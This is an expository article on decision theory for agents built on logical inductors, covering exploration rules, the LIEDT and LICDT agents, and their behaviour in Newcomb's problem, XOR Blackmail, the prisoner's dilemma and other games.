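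We can build an inductor with a program like the one in *Logical Induction*, but give one trader most of the starting wealth. Every day this trader puts all its money into conditional contracts that hold the expectation for the five at about 0.5 and the expectation for the ten at about 0. No other trader has enough money to move these figures much. The agent therefore takes the five, which does pay 0.5. The trader loses nothing on the five because its bets were accurate, and it gets back its stake on the ten because the agent didn't take the ten. It is then as rich as before and can do the same the next day.

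This assumes that the deductive process determines A_n and U_n by the following day. Garrabrant notes that if the results take longer, the trader can use the same trick on a more widely spaced sequence of days.

Better-informed traders can't correct the price. The trader who bet on digits of π got richer whenever the price was too low, and its growing orders pushed the price up. A trader who pays 2 cents for the contract in the table is also right about what the ten would bring, but it just gets its 2 cents back every day, so it never grows rich enough to move the price. No trader makes unlimited profits from the price of the ten, so that price is compatible with the logical induction criterion.

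Garrabrant sees this as another form of the spurious counterfactuals problem. The rich trader can keep the ten's expectation near 0 only because the agent responds by not taking the ten. But this agent fails only with an unlucky choice of inductor, while the proof-based agent failed, by Löb's theorem, whenever its proof search was long enough.

### How much the argument shows

Under Garrabrant's post, a reader asked whether a single trader with most of the wealth is representative of the difficulty. Someone replied that the dynamics of logical inductors are hard to analyse precisely, so researchers often have to consider worst cases. The respondent expected problems found this way to correspond to real ones in superintelligent agents, but called that a difficult question.

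Sam Eisenstat replied in the same discussion that ideas about provability can fix this particular example. Suppose the inductor assigns a price of 1 to every sentence that already has a proof, and its prices always respect the rules for "and", "or" and "not". The sentence "if A_n = 10, then U_n = 1" has a very short proof, because the payoff is just the action divided by ten. So "the agent takes the ten" and "the agent takes the ten and its payoff is 1" must have the same price. The conditional expectation of the payoff from taking the ten is then 1, however much money a trader bets against it, and the agent takes the ten.

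Eisenstat therefore treated the example as an illustration. His repair doesn't help with the decisions of real interest, where the agent can't prove in time what each action would yield and has to generalise from earlier cases. Alex Appel claimed in 2018 that Garrabrant's argument also fails for the standard algorithm, because of a loophole in how that algorithm limits traders' budgets.

### The agent has to take the action sometimes

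The reader who asked about the rich trader also suggested a remedy, in which the inductor gives traders who bet on each action enough money to keep that action's probability at or above some small number ε. The agent would then start every decision assuming that it might take either bill.

According to the reply, this wouldn't work because a conditional contract lapses whenever the agent doesn't take the action, however probable the action looked beforehand. The rich trader loses money only if the agent sometimes takes the ten.

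Taking every action now and then also avoids an older puzzle. Soares and Fallenstein considered a version of updateless decision theory that maximises expected payoff, and saw that it would have to condition on statements like "this program outputs a", most of which are false. They asked which laws of logic fail when one supposes a false statement, and weren't certain that the question is meaningful. If an agent takes each action on some hard-to-predict days, it is uncertain about each of these statements when it chooses, so ordinary conditional probabilities are enough.

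### Two rules for exploring

Garrabrant's exploration rule is the chicken rule with prices in place of proofs. For the two bills, the agent goes through these steps in order:

1. If P_n(A_n = 5) < ε, it takes the five.
2. If P_n(A_n = 10) < ε, it takes the ten.
3. Otherwise, it takes the bill with the higher conditional expectation, as before.

If the agent's expectations favour the ten, it takes the five exactly when the price of "the agent takes the five" is below ε. The quoted sentence therefore behaves like the self-referential sentences in the paradox-resistance theorem, and its price settles at about ε. Garrabrant states that this agent converges to taking the ten on all but a proportion ε of days. More precisely, the proportion of days on which it takes the five keeps coming back to about ε or lower.

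The other published rule separates the decision to explore from the choice of action. For each day n, let S_n be a sentence for which the theory proves

S_n ↔ (P_n(S_n) < ε).

The agent explores on day n if S_n is true. By the paradox-resistance theorem, the price of S_n tends to ε, and the proportion of exploration steps keeps returning to about ε.

On an exploration step, the agent takes whichever action has the lowest price conditional on exploring, P_n(A_n = a | S_n). This spreads the exploration steps evenly across the actions. If there are two actions and the conditional price of the ten stays at 30 cents, the agent takes the ten on every exploration step. A trader can then buy "the agent takes the ten, given that it explores" for 30 cents, receive $1 on every exploration step and get its money back on all other days. Such trades push the conditional prices towards 50 cents each. With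 k actions the prices tend to 1/k, so the agent takes each action as exploration on about ε/k of all days.

When the agent acts, it knows whether it is exploring, because it has computed P_n and can compare the price of S_n with ε. But the prices in P_n give exploration a probability of only about ε, so a conditional expectation calculated from them reflects both ordinary days and exploration days.

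### Why the exploration steps must be unpredictable

Exploring on a fixed timetable would be simpler, but the agent would still take the five on most days. Suppose it took the ten, and collected $10, on every hundredth day, whatever the prices were. An efficient program can easily recognise those days, so the rich trader could price the ten correctly on them and at 0 on all the others. On the other ninety-nine days the agent would take the five and the trader would get its money back.

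Demski and Garrabrant describe this as a failure to generalise. If an agent can tell that it isn't about to explore, it can treat exploration as a separate case whose results don't apply to its current decision. Exploration may be the only source of data about some actions, so the agent must not be able to ignore that data.

The sentences S_n prevent this because traders would profit from any efficient way of predicting them. Suppose ε is 0.01 and a program can pick out infinitely many days on which S_n is reliably true half the time. The price of S_n on those days still tends to 1 cent. A trader can buy one share on a selected day, wait for the bet to settle, and then buy another. It pays about 1 cent per share and receives 50 cents on average, so its profits grow without limit while its risk stays small, which is impossible against a logical inductor. If S_n were reliably true less than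 1% of the time on the selected days, a trader could profit by selling. So no efficient program can pick out days on which exploration is reliably more or less likely than on others.

The protection works only against predictors with limited computing time, because a predictor that calculates the price of S_n precisely enough can still tell whether the agent will explore.

### The two agents

LIEDT and LICDT both explore when S_n is true, and they choose their exploratory actions in the same way. On all other days they use different expectations:

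- LIEDT takes the action a with the highest E_n(U_n | A_n = a).
- LICDT takes the action a with the highest E_n(U_n | A_n = a and S_n).

LIEDT applies the rule of evidential decision theory to the inductor's prices. The contracts behind its estimate for taking the ten settle whenever the agent takes the ten, whether or not it is exploring, while those behind LICDT's estimate settle only when the agent takes the ten as an exploration step.

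LICDT's restriction is supposed to separate what an action causes from what usually accompanies it, much as a randomised controlled trial does in medicine. In the medical case against evidential decision theory, people who give up the pleasant habit may be healthier on average because many of them never had the underlying cause of the illness. But if S_n has no connection with the illness, an agent that gives up the habit only because S_n happened to be true learns nothing about its health from doing so. The spurious benefit therefore disappears if the agent judges the action by such occasions alone.

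Exploration also keeps both formulas from eventually dividing by a number close to zero. The price of "A_n = a and S_n" tends to ε/k, and the price of "A_n = a" can't stay below that by any fixed margin. Both agents add their observations to the deductive process, so their choices take into account everything they have observed so far.

Researchers at MIRI were discussing both agents soon after logical induction appeared in 2016, but it is unclear who invented them. LIEDT was the obvious first design to try, and LICDT is a slight variation on it. Garrabrant thought that Jessica Taylor, one of his co-authors on *Logical Induction*, might have come up with LICDT. Researchers were not especially keen on either agent and mainly used them as simple baselines to improve on.

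### A case where both agents learn the best action

Suppose the payoff depends only on the action. Action a pays the same amount u(a) on every day, whichever agent takes it and for whatever reason, and no two actions pay the same. LIEDT and LICDT then both learn to take the best action on every day that isn't an exploration step. The proof has four steps:

1. For every day n, the sentence "if A_n = a, then U_n = u(a)" is a theorem. Its proof may be very long, but the deductive process can always find one by running the agent and the environment. By provability induction, the price of this sentence tends to 1, so the price of "A_n = a and U_n is not u(a)" tends to 0.
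2. Because of exploration, the price of "A_n = a and S_n" tends to ε/k, which is above 0. In the long run, the price of "A_n = a" is at least about that high.
3. The probability of a wrong payoff, conditional on the action, is at most about the price in step 1 divided by the price in step 2. The top of this fraction tends to 0 and the bottom doesn't, so the fraction tends to 0. Both agents' expectations for action a therefore tend to u(a).
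4. Let g be the difference between the best payoff and the second best. Once every expectation is within less than g/2 of the true payoff, the best action has the highest expectation, and both agents take it.

If an agent always takes the five, step 3 fails for the ten because the denominator also tends to 0.

The theorem requires all payoffs to differ only because it concerns which action the agent takes. If two actions tied for best, tiny errors in the prices could make the agent switch between them forever without reducing its payoff. Like most results about logical inductors, the theorem gives no bound on how long the agent takes to learn.

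In the two-bill example with ε = 0.01, if a rich trader is still holding the ten's expectation near 0, the agent takes the five on ordinary days. Over 10,000 days, it explores about 100 times and takes the ten on about 50 of those days. If the trader sells one of the 2-cent contracts each day, the trader loses 98 cents on each of those 50 days, or $49 in total, and breaks even on the other days. The buyers collect the $49 and can afford larger orders. Eventually the ten's expectation rises above 0.5, and the agent switches to the ten.

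After that, it takes the ten on 99.5% of days and the five on 0.5%, for an average of $9.975 a day. Exploration costs it 2.5 cents a day compared with always taking the ten. Garrabrant's version of the chicken rule makes the agent take the five about 1% of the time, which costs 5 cents a day.

In the first 10,000 days after the switch, about 9,950 days inform LIEDT's estimate for the ten, while only about 50 inform LICDT's. The two estimates still agree because the ten pays $10 whether or not the agent is exploring.

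A smaller ε makes exploration cheaper but learning slower. With ε = 0.0001, exploration costs only 0.025 cents a day once the agent prefers the ten. But an agent that starts out preferring the five would take the ten only about once in 20,000 days, and it would lose $5 on each day it took the five.

### Disastrous actions

Losing 2.5 cents a day hardly matters, but exploration can do far more damage. Suppose the agent can also press a button that destroys it. With three actions and ε = 0.01, it presses the button on about one day in 300. If we treat the exploration steps as random, it has about a 96% chance of pressing the button within 1,000 days. Reducing ε to 0.0001 only delays the problem, because the agent then has about the same chance of pressing it within 100,000 days. Garrabrant calls this the obvious problem with exploration, since an agent that makes many decisions will eventually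 take the disastrous action.

Accurate beliefs don't protect the agent, because S_n doesn't depend on the stakes. The agent may know from the start, from a proof or a good theory, that the button would destroy it, and still press it when exploring. A person might instead explore only when the information seemed worth the risk. The convergence theorem doesn't help either, because it assumes that the agent faces the same choices and payoffs every day whatever it has done before, and an agent destroyed by the button has no later days on which to use what it learned.

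The proof-based agent avoided this problem because having the chicken rule was enough, and it never had to act on it. An agent that relies on a logical inductor's prices has to actually press the button sometimes. The inductor is calibrated, so it can keep the price of "the agent presses the button" near one in 300 only if the agent presses the button about that often. If the agent stopped, the price would fall towards 0, and the estimate of what the button does could again be anything.

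## What do these agents learn when a predictor or another player reasons about them?

Exploration can mislead an agent even when it barely reduces the agent's reward. Exploration steps are designed to be hard to predict, so the agent learns an action's payoff when nobody expects that action. If the payoff depends on what a predictor or another player expects, it may be very different when the agent takes the action reliably. LIEDT and LICDT can miss this difference, which costs them nearly all the money in Newcomb's problem.

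### Newcomb's problem with an equally good predictor

Abram Demski has turned Newcomb's problem into a daily choice for agents of this kind. Write p for P_n(A_n = 1), the inductor's price on day n for "the agent takes one box". The payoff is

U_n = 10p − 1 if the agent takes one box,

U_n = 10p if it takes both.

The predictor is the agent's own inductor, so it can forecast the agent as well as the agent can forecast itself. It is never completely sure what the agent will do, so it puts an amount of money in the opaque box proportional to p, the probability it gives to one-boxing. Taking one box costs the agent 1, which represents the money it leaves behind in the transparent box.

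The agent has already computed p when it chooses, and by the introspection theorem the inductor's estimate of p is almost exact. Exploration keeps small errors in the prices from growing when the agent conditions on an action. LIEDT's expectations therefore approach 10p − 1 for one box and 10p for both. Taking both boxes looks better by 1 whatever p is, so LIEDT eventually takes both on every day that isn't an exploration step. LICDT does the same, because looking only at exploration steps doesn't change p.

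The inductor is calibrated, so in the long run p matches how often the agent takes one box. The agent's average payoff is then 10p − p = 9p, which is highest when p is 1.

| Price p of "the agent takes one box" | Payoff from one box | Payoff from both boxes | Long-run average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.995 | 8.95 | 9.95 | 8.955 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 5 | 4.5 |
| 0.005 | −0.95 | 0.05 | 0.045 |

Suppose ε is 0.01 and the agent starts out preferring one box, as in the top row. On the 0.5% of days when it explores by taking both, it gets 9.95 instead of 8.95. It learns that taking both yields 1 more and switches. The inductor's predictions adjust, p falls to 0.005, and the agent ends up in the bottom row with an average of 0.045 a day. An agent that reliably took one box would get about 9, which is 200 times as much. The agent in the bottom row has no reason to switch back, because it gets −0.95 when it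 explores by taking one box.

Both of the agent's estimates are correct here, whereas the agent that always took the five-dollar bill had a false belief about the ten, which exploration corrected. On a day when p is 0.005, taking one box would pay −0.95, so a trader who bet on a payoff of 9 would lose money.

Garrabrant found the same failure in a version with the two bills. The payoff is (A_n + 100 · P_n(A_n = 5))/1000, so the agent gets a little for taking the ten and far more if the inductor assigns a high probability to its taking the five. An agent that reliably took the five would get about 0.105 a day. Garrabrant's exploring agent eventually takes the ten on about 99% of days, and with ε = 0.01 it averages about 0.011.

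### Why the exploration data mislead

Garrabrant's explanation is that the agent can take an action either because the action has the highest expected payoff or because the exploration rule fired. The two cases may differ in running time, but more importantly, they differ in how well others can predict them. If the agent takes one box because that is its settled preference, the inductor predicts this and p is high. If it takes one box only because S_n happened to be true, p still reflects its usual behaviour. The action therefore varies during exploration while the prediction stays the same, and the agent learns that its action makes no difference to the prediction. *Predictable Exploration*, Demski's post seeking a remedy, describes the problem as learning what happens when the agent acts "unpredictably, rather than predictably".

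If the agent explored on a timetable, the predictor could respond to the exploratory choice. But the agent could predict the timetable too, which would bring back the problem that unpredictable exploration was meant to solve.

A causal decision theorist could defend the agent with the standard argument for two-boxing, which fits LICDT well enough. The argument is more awkward for LIEDT, whose evidential rule normally recommends one box because the action is evidence about the prediction. But LIEDT already knows the prediction when it chooses, so it learns nothing more about it from its action.

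The difficulty also arises in value-based reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from its rewards how much each action is worth. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues prove that in Newcomb-like problems, such an agent can converge only to a ratifiable policy, meaning one that chooses only actions that are optimal given that the agent follows that policy. Always taking one box isn't ratifiable in Demski's problem, because if the agent followed that policy, p would be close to 1, and taking both boxes would pay 10 instead of 9.

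### A predictor that foresees exploration

Now suppose that the predictor knows exactly what the agent will do, including on exploration steps. Replacing p with 1 when the agent takes one box and 0 when it takes both gives

U_n = 9 if the agent takes one box,

U_n = 0 if it takes both.

The payoff now depends only on the action, so the convergence theorem for fixed payoffs applies, and both LIEDT and LICDT learn to take one box. With ε = 0.01, they average 8.955 a day. LICDT learns this even though causal decision theory normally recommends taking both boxes. On its exploration steps, the money appears whenever it takes one box, so it treats the prediction as if its action caused it.

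An imperfect predictor can also have this effect. Suppose it foresees the agent's actual choice on a fraction r of days and relies on p on the others, and the agent can't tell which days are which. Taking one box then gains the agent 10r on average and loses it 1, so both agents take one box if r is above 10%.

The predictor's overall accuracy matters much less than whether its forecast changes when the agent explores. In Demski's problem, the inductor gives two-boxing a probability of 99.5%, and the agent takes both boxes on 99.5% of days. In the classical problem with a million dollars at stake, an accuracy of 50.05% was enough for evidential decision theory to recommend one box. The inductor is far more accurate than that, but LIEDT still takes both boxes because the forecast doesn't change when the agent explores.

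### Agent Simulates Predictor

In Demski's problem, the agent and the predictor are equally powerful. The agent does no better if it is more powerful than the predictor. Agent Simulates Predictor is a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent has enough computing time to run the predictor's program and see its prediction.

Researchers first studied the problem for agents that search for proofs. In *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor*, the agent takes one box and gets the million if it reasons in ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, while the predictor uses the weaker Peano arithmetic. The agent fails when the two swap systems, so the hard version of the problem is the one where the agent has more computing time but the predictor has a stronger logic.

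Demski explains in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* that computing time is the only difference that matters between logical inductors, because an inductor with enough time learns to trust stronger proof systems. He therefore lets the agent run its inductor up to day n, while the predictor has to stop at some much earlier day f(n). The predictor might fill the box if it gives at least a 95% probability that the agent will take one box. Even with less time, if the agent settles on either choice, the predictor eventually gets that choice right every time.

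Let the transparent box hold $1,000 and the opaque box $1,000,000 when full, and let ε be 0.01 again. An agent that starts out taking one box gets $1,000,000 when it isn't exploring. The predictor can't foresee the exploration steps, so the agent gets $1,001,000 when it explores by taking both boxes. It learns that taking both pays $1,000 more and starts doing so regularly. The predictor's probability that the agent takes one box then drops below 95%, and the opaque box is empty from then on. Taking both now pays $1,000 and taking one pays nothing, so the agent still finds taking both better by $1,000. *Asymptotic Decision Theory (Improved Writeup)* describes the same process, which ends with the agent getting $1,000 a round instead of $1,000,000.

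Thinking for longer doesn't help the agent, because it can already calculate whether the box is full, and it is right that taking both pays more on any particular day. It does badly because a predictor with less time can still work out how such an agent generally behaves. Asymptotic decision theory, a later proposal that doesn't need exploration, does better by learning to take one box here.

### The prisoner's dilemma against an imitator

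In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose that cooperating costs a player $1 and gives the other player $10. If both cooperate, each gets $9, and if both defect, neither gets anything. But each player gets $1 more by defecting, whatever the other player does.

Garrabrant considers an opponent of similar power that tries to imitate the agent. Suppose the opponent cooperates with probability p, where p is its inductor's price for "the agent cooperates". The agent then expects 10p − 1 from cooperating and 10p from defecting. These are the payoffs in Demski's version of Newcomb's problem, so the result is the same. If the agent starts out cooperating, the opponent doesn't foresee its exploratory defections, so each one earns the agent an extra dollar. The agent learns to defect, and the opponent learns to expect this and cooperates less and less.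 The agent sees this decline but treats it as unrelated to its own choice. With ε = 0.01, it ends up with about 4.5 cents a day, when it could have had nearly $9.

These agents do much better against exact copies of themselves. If both players run the same program on the same inputs, the same sentence S_n triggers exploration in both, so they explore in the same way on the same days, and each cooperates whenever the other does. The opponent is in effect a perfect predictor, and both LIEDT and LICDT learn to cooperate. But this requires the two programs to match even in their exploration steps. If each player used its own self-referential sentences, and neither could predict the other's, both would learn to defect.

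An inductor has enough information to support cooperation. Demski describes NicerBot, a strategy that cooperates with a probability slightly higher than its estimate of the probability that the other player will cooperate. It only needs to read one price and use a self-referential sentence as a source of randomness. When two NicerBots play each other, each cooperates with a slightly higher probability than it expects from the other, and both end up cooperating.

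LIEDT and LICDT nevertheless defect against NicerBot. If NicerBot adds one percentage point to its estimate, the agent's expected payoffs are 10(p + 0.01) − 1 for cooperating and 10(p + 0.01) for defecting, so defecting pays a dollar more. Two NicerBots aren't in equilibrium either, because each could gain by cooperating slightly less often than the other. Demski thinks a shrewd opponent would hold out for an even more generous strategy.

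In a comment under *Predictable Exploration*, a reader described exploration as systematically cutting the links between an agent's action and anything that might predict it. The exploration rule cuts these links whether or not they help the agent. In the prisoner's dilemma, a link to a partner who would cooperate with a predictable cooperator is worth keeping. In matching pennies, where one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ, the link is worth cutting because a predictable player loses.

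### Several inductor-based agents in one game

In late 2017 Demski wrote that nobody understood the game theory of LIDT agents very well. In 2018 Alex Appel proved a partial answer in *Logical Inductors Converge to Correlated Equilibria (Kinda)*.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which nobody can gain by changing strategy alone. If the players randomise, they do so independently. A correlated equilibrium does not require this independence. It is a probability distribution over joint outcomes in which no player, knowing only its own move, can expect to gain by switching to another. Traffic lights produce a correlated equilibrium. A driver with a green light can infer that the cross traffic has a red light and so does best to drive on, while a driver with a red light does best to stop.

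In Appel's setting, a finite number of players, each with a finite number of actions, play the same game every day. Each player takes the action with the highest conditional expectation, except on exploration steps, which continue forever but make up a share of days that shrinks to zero. Appel also assumes "no subjective dependencies", meaning that, in the long run, a player's probabilities for the other players' moves don't change when it conditions on its own move.

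Under these conditions, the players' record of joint outcomes approaches correlated equilibria. The proof adapts a 1997 argument about players whose forecasts are calibrated, and runs roughly as follows:

1. Take the proportion of days on which each joint outcome has occurred so far. These proportions always lie between 0 and 1, so on some infinite sequence of days they converge to a limit. The aim is to show that any such limit is a correlated equilibrium.
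2. Sort the days into small groups according to the prices that a player's inductor gives to the joint outcomes. The groups have to overlap and fade into one another, because traders can't use sharp thresholds.
3. Suppose that, in some group, an action a is never the best choice by conditional expectation. The player learns this from ordinary play or from exploration, and the share of days on which it takes a in that group falls to zero. Appel proves this step separately, in *Logical Inductor Lemmas*.
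4. By calibration, the outcomes in each group occur about as often as the prices imply. So on the days when the player takes a, the other players' moves follow a weighted average of forecasts to which a was the best response.
5. Since there are no subjective dependencies, each forecast of the others' moves is the same whatever the player does. Expected payoffs then vary in a straight line with the forecast, so an action that is best for each of several forecasts is also best for their average. Hence a is the best response to what the others actually do when the player takes a, which is what a correlated equilibrium requires.

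In the prisoner's dilemma, the only correlated equilibrium is for both players to always defect, because defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect such agents to learn to cooperate. Cooperation requires either a dependency that the theorem excludes, as with exact copies, or a different kind of agent. For example, the bidding agents in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) can sustain cooperation in repeated play.

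The assumption about dependencies fails when one player is much more powerful. Appel's example is a game of matching pennies in which the agent wants the coins to differ. Its much stronger opponent can foresee its ordinary choices but not its exploration steps. Suppose the agent gets $1 if the coins differ, 1 cent if both show heads and nothing if both show tails. In the only Nash equilibrium, both players choose heads at random about half the time, and the agent gets about 50 cents a round. Appel argues that the agent instead learns to play heads almost every time and gets about 1 cent a round.

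The agent's estimate for tails can't stay lower than that. If it did, the agent would play tails only when exploring, the opponent wouldn't predict it, and tails would look very profitable. So the agent sometimes plays tails deliberately, and then the opponent matches it. The estimate for tails settles at about 1 cent, which means that when the agent plays tails, the opponent also plays tails about 99% of the time. When the agent plays heads, the opponent almost never plays tails. The agent's own move is therefore strong evidence about the opponent's move, and the result is neither a Nash equilibrium nor a correlated one.

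Appel suggests that roughly equal computing power is enough to rule out such dependencies, but doesn't prove it. A reader asked whether the assumption provably holds in any non-trivial case, for example when the players are perfectly symmetric. Symmetry alone can't be enough, because the moves of two exact copies that explore together depend on each other completely.

Appel doesn't expect the players to reach Nash equilibria in general, though they might in practice, since every Nash equilibrium is also a correlated equilibrium. In some games the only Nash equilibrium is unstable, so players who respond to their forecasts move further away from it after any small deviation. *Sink equilibria and the attractors of learning in games* (2025) cites results that other learning algorithms don't converge to Nash equilibria in general games.

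Appel also sketches how two inductors could settle on a correlated equilibrium that isn't a Nash equilibrium. In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other. Each prefers to go straight while the other swerves, but a crash is the worst outcome for both. Suppose driver A's inductor has a rich trader that pushes down the expected payoff of swerving on even-numbered days, and driver B's has one that does the same on odd-numbered days. A then goes straight on even days and B on odd days. Each inductor learns the other's pattern, and each driver learns to swerve when the other goes straight.

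The pattern probably continues after the traders run out of money, because a driver who explores by going straight on the wrong day crashes. Each driver ends up going straight half the time, and both do so on the same day only when exploring. No Nash equilibrium of the single game has these frequencies, although taking turns is a Nash equilibrium of the infinitely repeated game. Appel has no proof that inductors behave like this in general, but finds it very plausible that they pick up such habits by accident and then keep them.

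## When do LIEDT and LICDT give different answers?

LIEDT and LICDT give the same answer to Newcomb's problem, although evidential and causal decision theory disagree about it. Both agents take two boxes if the predictor has only the information their own inductor has, and one box if it can also predict when they will explore. They agree in most other problems too. They can give different answers when the reward for an action depends on whether the agent took it as exploration. Demski, who compared the two agents in detail, doubts that such problems are fair tests.

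### Why they usually agree

Suppose an agent settles on one action and takes the others only when exploring. LIEDT's estimates for those other actions then use only exploration steps, as LICDT's do, so the two give the same estimates. Only the estimates for the usual action can differ, because LIEDT also counts steps when the agent isn't exploring.

Suppose the five-dollar bill always pays 0.5, while the ten pays 1 when the agent chooses it deliberately and 0 when the agent chooses it by exploration. LICDT uses only exploration steps, so its estimate for the ten tends to 0 and it takes the five. LIEDT could settle on either bill, depending on which it prefers at the start. With ε = 0.01, if it starts out preferring the ten, nearly all its tens are deliberate, so its estimate for the ten is about 0.995 and it keeps taking the ten. If it starts out preferring the five, it takes the ten only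 when exploring and gets nothing, so it keeps taking the five.

Demski excludes problems like this one from the comparison because the payoff depends on the agent's reasons as well as its action. If that were allowed, someone could build an environment to punish whichever decision theory they disliked.

CDT and EDT traditionally disagree for a different reason. In a causal graph, CDT cuts the links to an action from its causes, while EDT leaves them in place. This changes the answer only if the action gives the agent new information about one of the action's causes. In the medical case, the underlying cause makes people fond of the pleasant habit. Someone who has noticed this fondness learns nothing more about their health by indulging it, so even EDT gives them no reason to abstain. Philosophers call this the tickle defence of EDT.

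LIEDT is in a similar position against an equally powerful predictor, because it already knows the prediction when it chooses.

### XOR Blackmail

The tickle defence made the medical cases look like weak evidence against EDT, at least for an artificial agent that knows its own goals. *Exploiting EDT* (Fallenstein 2014) therefore described a case that Fallenstein and Soares had found more convincing. An agent that trades shares thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. A researcher who can predict the agent finds out whether there is a scandal and whether the agent would pay $100 million if asked. The researcher sends a message requesting the money only if there is a scandal or the agent will pay, but not both. The message explains all this.

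The case later became known as XOR Blackmail, after the logical operation "exactly one of". *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) uses a version about a house that may have termites. In Yudkowsky's *Termite dilemma*, the letter asks for $1,000 and the infestation would cost $1,000,000. Yudkowsky objects to the name there because the predictor didn't put the termites in the house, so this isn't what people normally mean by blackmail.

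In Demski's version for logical inductors, a hard-to-predict disaster happens on 1% of days and costs 2. Paying costs 1, and the letter arrives only if either the disaster happens or the agent pays, but not both.

| How the agent responds to letters | Disaster (1% of days) | No disaster (99% of days) | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always pays | no letter, loses 2 | letter, loses 1 | −1.01 |
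| Never pays | letter, loses 2 | no letter, loses nothing | −0.02 |

The disaster is equally common in both rows. Paying changes only which days the letters arrive on, and an agent that pays receives a letter on 99% of days.

EDT nevertheless recommends paying once the letter has arrived. If the agent pays, there is no disaster and it loses 1. If it refuses, there is a disaster and it loses 2. CDT recommends refusing, because the payment can't affect the disaster. David Lewis accused EDT of managing the news, meaning that it picks actions for what they indicate as well as for what they cause. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, think Lewis was right about EDT but that Newcomb's problem doesn't show it, since some rival theories also take one box. One of these is Yudkowsky and Soares's functional decision theory, which takes one box but refuses to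 pay the blackmailer.

### LICDT learns to pay

One would expect LICDT to side with CDT and refuse. Demski proved that it learns to pay, if the blackmailer can foresee its exploration steps as well as its ordinary choices:

1. When a letter arrives, the agent adds this fact to its deductive process, so all its estimates take the letter as given.
2. If it explores by paying, the letter's condition implies that there is no disaster. The payoff is −1.
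3. If it explores by refusing, the condition implies that there is a disaster. The payoff is −2.
4. The inductor comes to predict both payoffs accurately. LICDT's estimates tend to −1 for paying and −2 for refusing, so it pays whenever it gets a letter and isn't exploring.

LIEDT pays for the same reason.

LICDT was supposed to work like a randomised trial. The agent does vary its response more or less at random, and across all days the disaster is unrelated to that response. But the agent learns only from the days on which a letter arrived, and the blackmailer chose those days by looking at both the response and the disaster. Similarly, any drug would look like a perfect cure in a medical trial that kept only the patients who took the drug and stayed well, or who went without it and fell ill.

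The result changes if the blackmailer can predict only the agent's usual behaviour. Suppose the agent usually pays, so that letters arrive on days without a disaster. When it occasionally explores by refusing, there is still no disaster and it saves 1, so it learns to refuse. From then on, letters arrive only when there is a disaster, and paying would add 1 to the loss. Both agents therefore keep refusing.

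| | Predictor foresees exploration | Predictor foresees only usual behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | both agents take one box | both agents take two boxes |
| XOR Blackmail | both agents pay | both agents refuse |

The middle column gives the traditional answers of EDT, and the right column gives those of CDT. The predictor determines which column applies, whether the agent is LIEDT or LICDT. An agent does best if it takes one box and refuses to pay, but neither column has both answers, so an exploring agent loses money in one problem or the other.

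### Can self-knowledge protect the agent?

MIRI claimed in *New paper*, its announcement of functional decision theory, that tickle defences don't help EDT in XOR Blackmail. Demski had tried one in the discussion under Fallenstein's post. An agent that already knows it is the kind that pays could reason that the researcher has predicted payment. The message must then mean that there is no scandal, whatever the agent does now, so refusing would save it the money.

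Demski found two reasons to doubt this. When the agent supposes that it refuses, it may well conclude that the researcher foresaw the refusal. And if the agent uses the chicken rule, it can't be certain that it will pay, because the rule might make it do something else. It is certain only that the researcher predicted correctly, so it pays.

Demski pointed out that an EDT agent that heard about the scheme beforehand would send the researcher's e-mails straight to the spam folder. Fallenstein compared this to a CDT agent that expects to face Newcomb's problem and pays for a potion that leaves it too weak to lift two boxes. Both agents take steps to stop themselves from following their own theory later.

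### Refusing for a bad reason

Demski later noticed that LIEDT and LICDT can escape the blackmail, even when the blackmailer foresees everything, if they explore by doing something else whenever they are more than 1 − ε sure of taking a particular action. With two actions, this is the same as Garrabrant's rule of taking any action whose price is below ε.

The argument needs the disaster to be much rarer than exploration. Let ε be 0.01 and let the disaster strike on one day in 100,000:

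1. Suppose the agent receives a letter and pays on at least 1% of all days.
2. It can refuse a letter only on a day with a disaster, which is at most one day in 100,000. So it pays in response to at least 99.9% of the letters it receives.
3. The inductor learns this. When a letter arrives, it gives "the agent pays" a price above 99%.
4. The exploration rule now makes the agent refuse. But if the agent refuses, letters arrive only on days with a disaster, which contradicts the supposition in step 1.

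So the agent pays on fewer than 1% of days, and on most days the blackmailer finds that the agent would have refused and sends nothing. With ε = 0.01, this argument works only if the disaster happens on fewer than about one day in 10,000, so it doesn't apply to Demski's original version, where the disaster has a 1% chance.

The agent gets a good result for a reason that Demski considers absurd. It still expects a higher payoff from paying, and refuses only because it has become too confident that it will pay. Its confidence keeps returning to the 99% limit. If its confidence stays close to that limit, calibration implies that it pays in response to about 99 letters for every one it refuses. It then pays on roughly 99 days in 100,000 and loses an average of about 0.001 a day, compared with about 1 for an agent that always pays.

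### Transparent Newcomb

The same rule makes the agent lose the prize in a version of Newcomb's problem where it can see into both boxes. In Demski's *CDT=EDT=UDT*, the small box holds $100, and the large box holds either $1,000 or nothing. A perfect predictor first simulates the agent in front of two full boxes. If the simulated agent takes only the large box, the real agent also finds both boxes full. Otherwise, the large box is empty.

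An agent that would leave the small box gets $1,000, and an agent that would take both gets $100. Not everyone accepts that this makes leaving the small box rational, since the agent can see that it is giving up $100. Yudkowsky and Soares think it is rational. The philosopher Schwarz disagrees, and traces their view to the idea that a pattern of behaviour is rational if it serves the agent well.

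Suppose the agent explores by acting against its near-certainties, and suppose it sees a full large box on infinitely many days. The predictor is perfect, so the agent takes only the large box on each of those days. The inductor's price for "the agent takes only the large box", given that the agent sees it full, therefore tends to 1. Once this price is above 1 − ε, the exploration rule makes an agent that sees a full box take both. The predictor predicts this and leaves the large box empty, which contradicts the assumption. So the agent sees a full box only finitely many times. After that the box is empty every day, because in each simulation the exploration rule makes the agent take both.

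*CDT=EDT=UDT* also considers an agent that explores pseudorandomly, regardless of how sure it is of its choice. Its behavior can depend on which traders start out rich. If a rich trader bets that taking both boxes would be a catastrophe, the agent leaves the small box, finds the large box full on most days, and collects $1,000. If a rich trader bets that taking both would be wonderful, the agent would take both, so it usually finds the large box empty.

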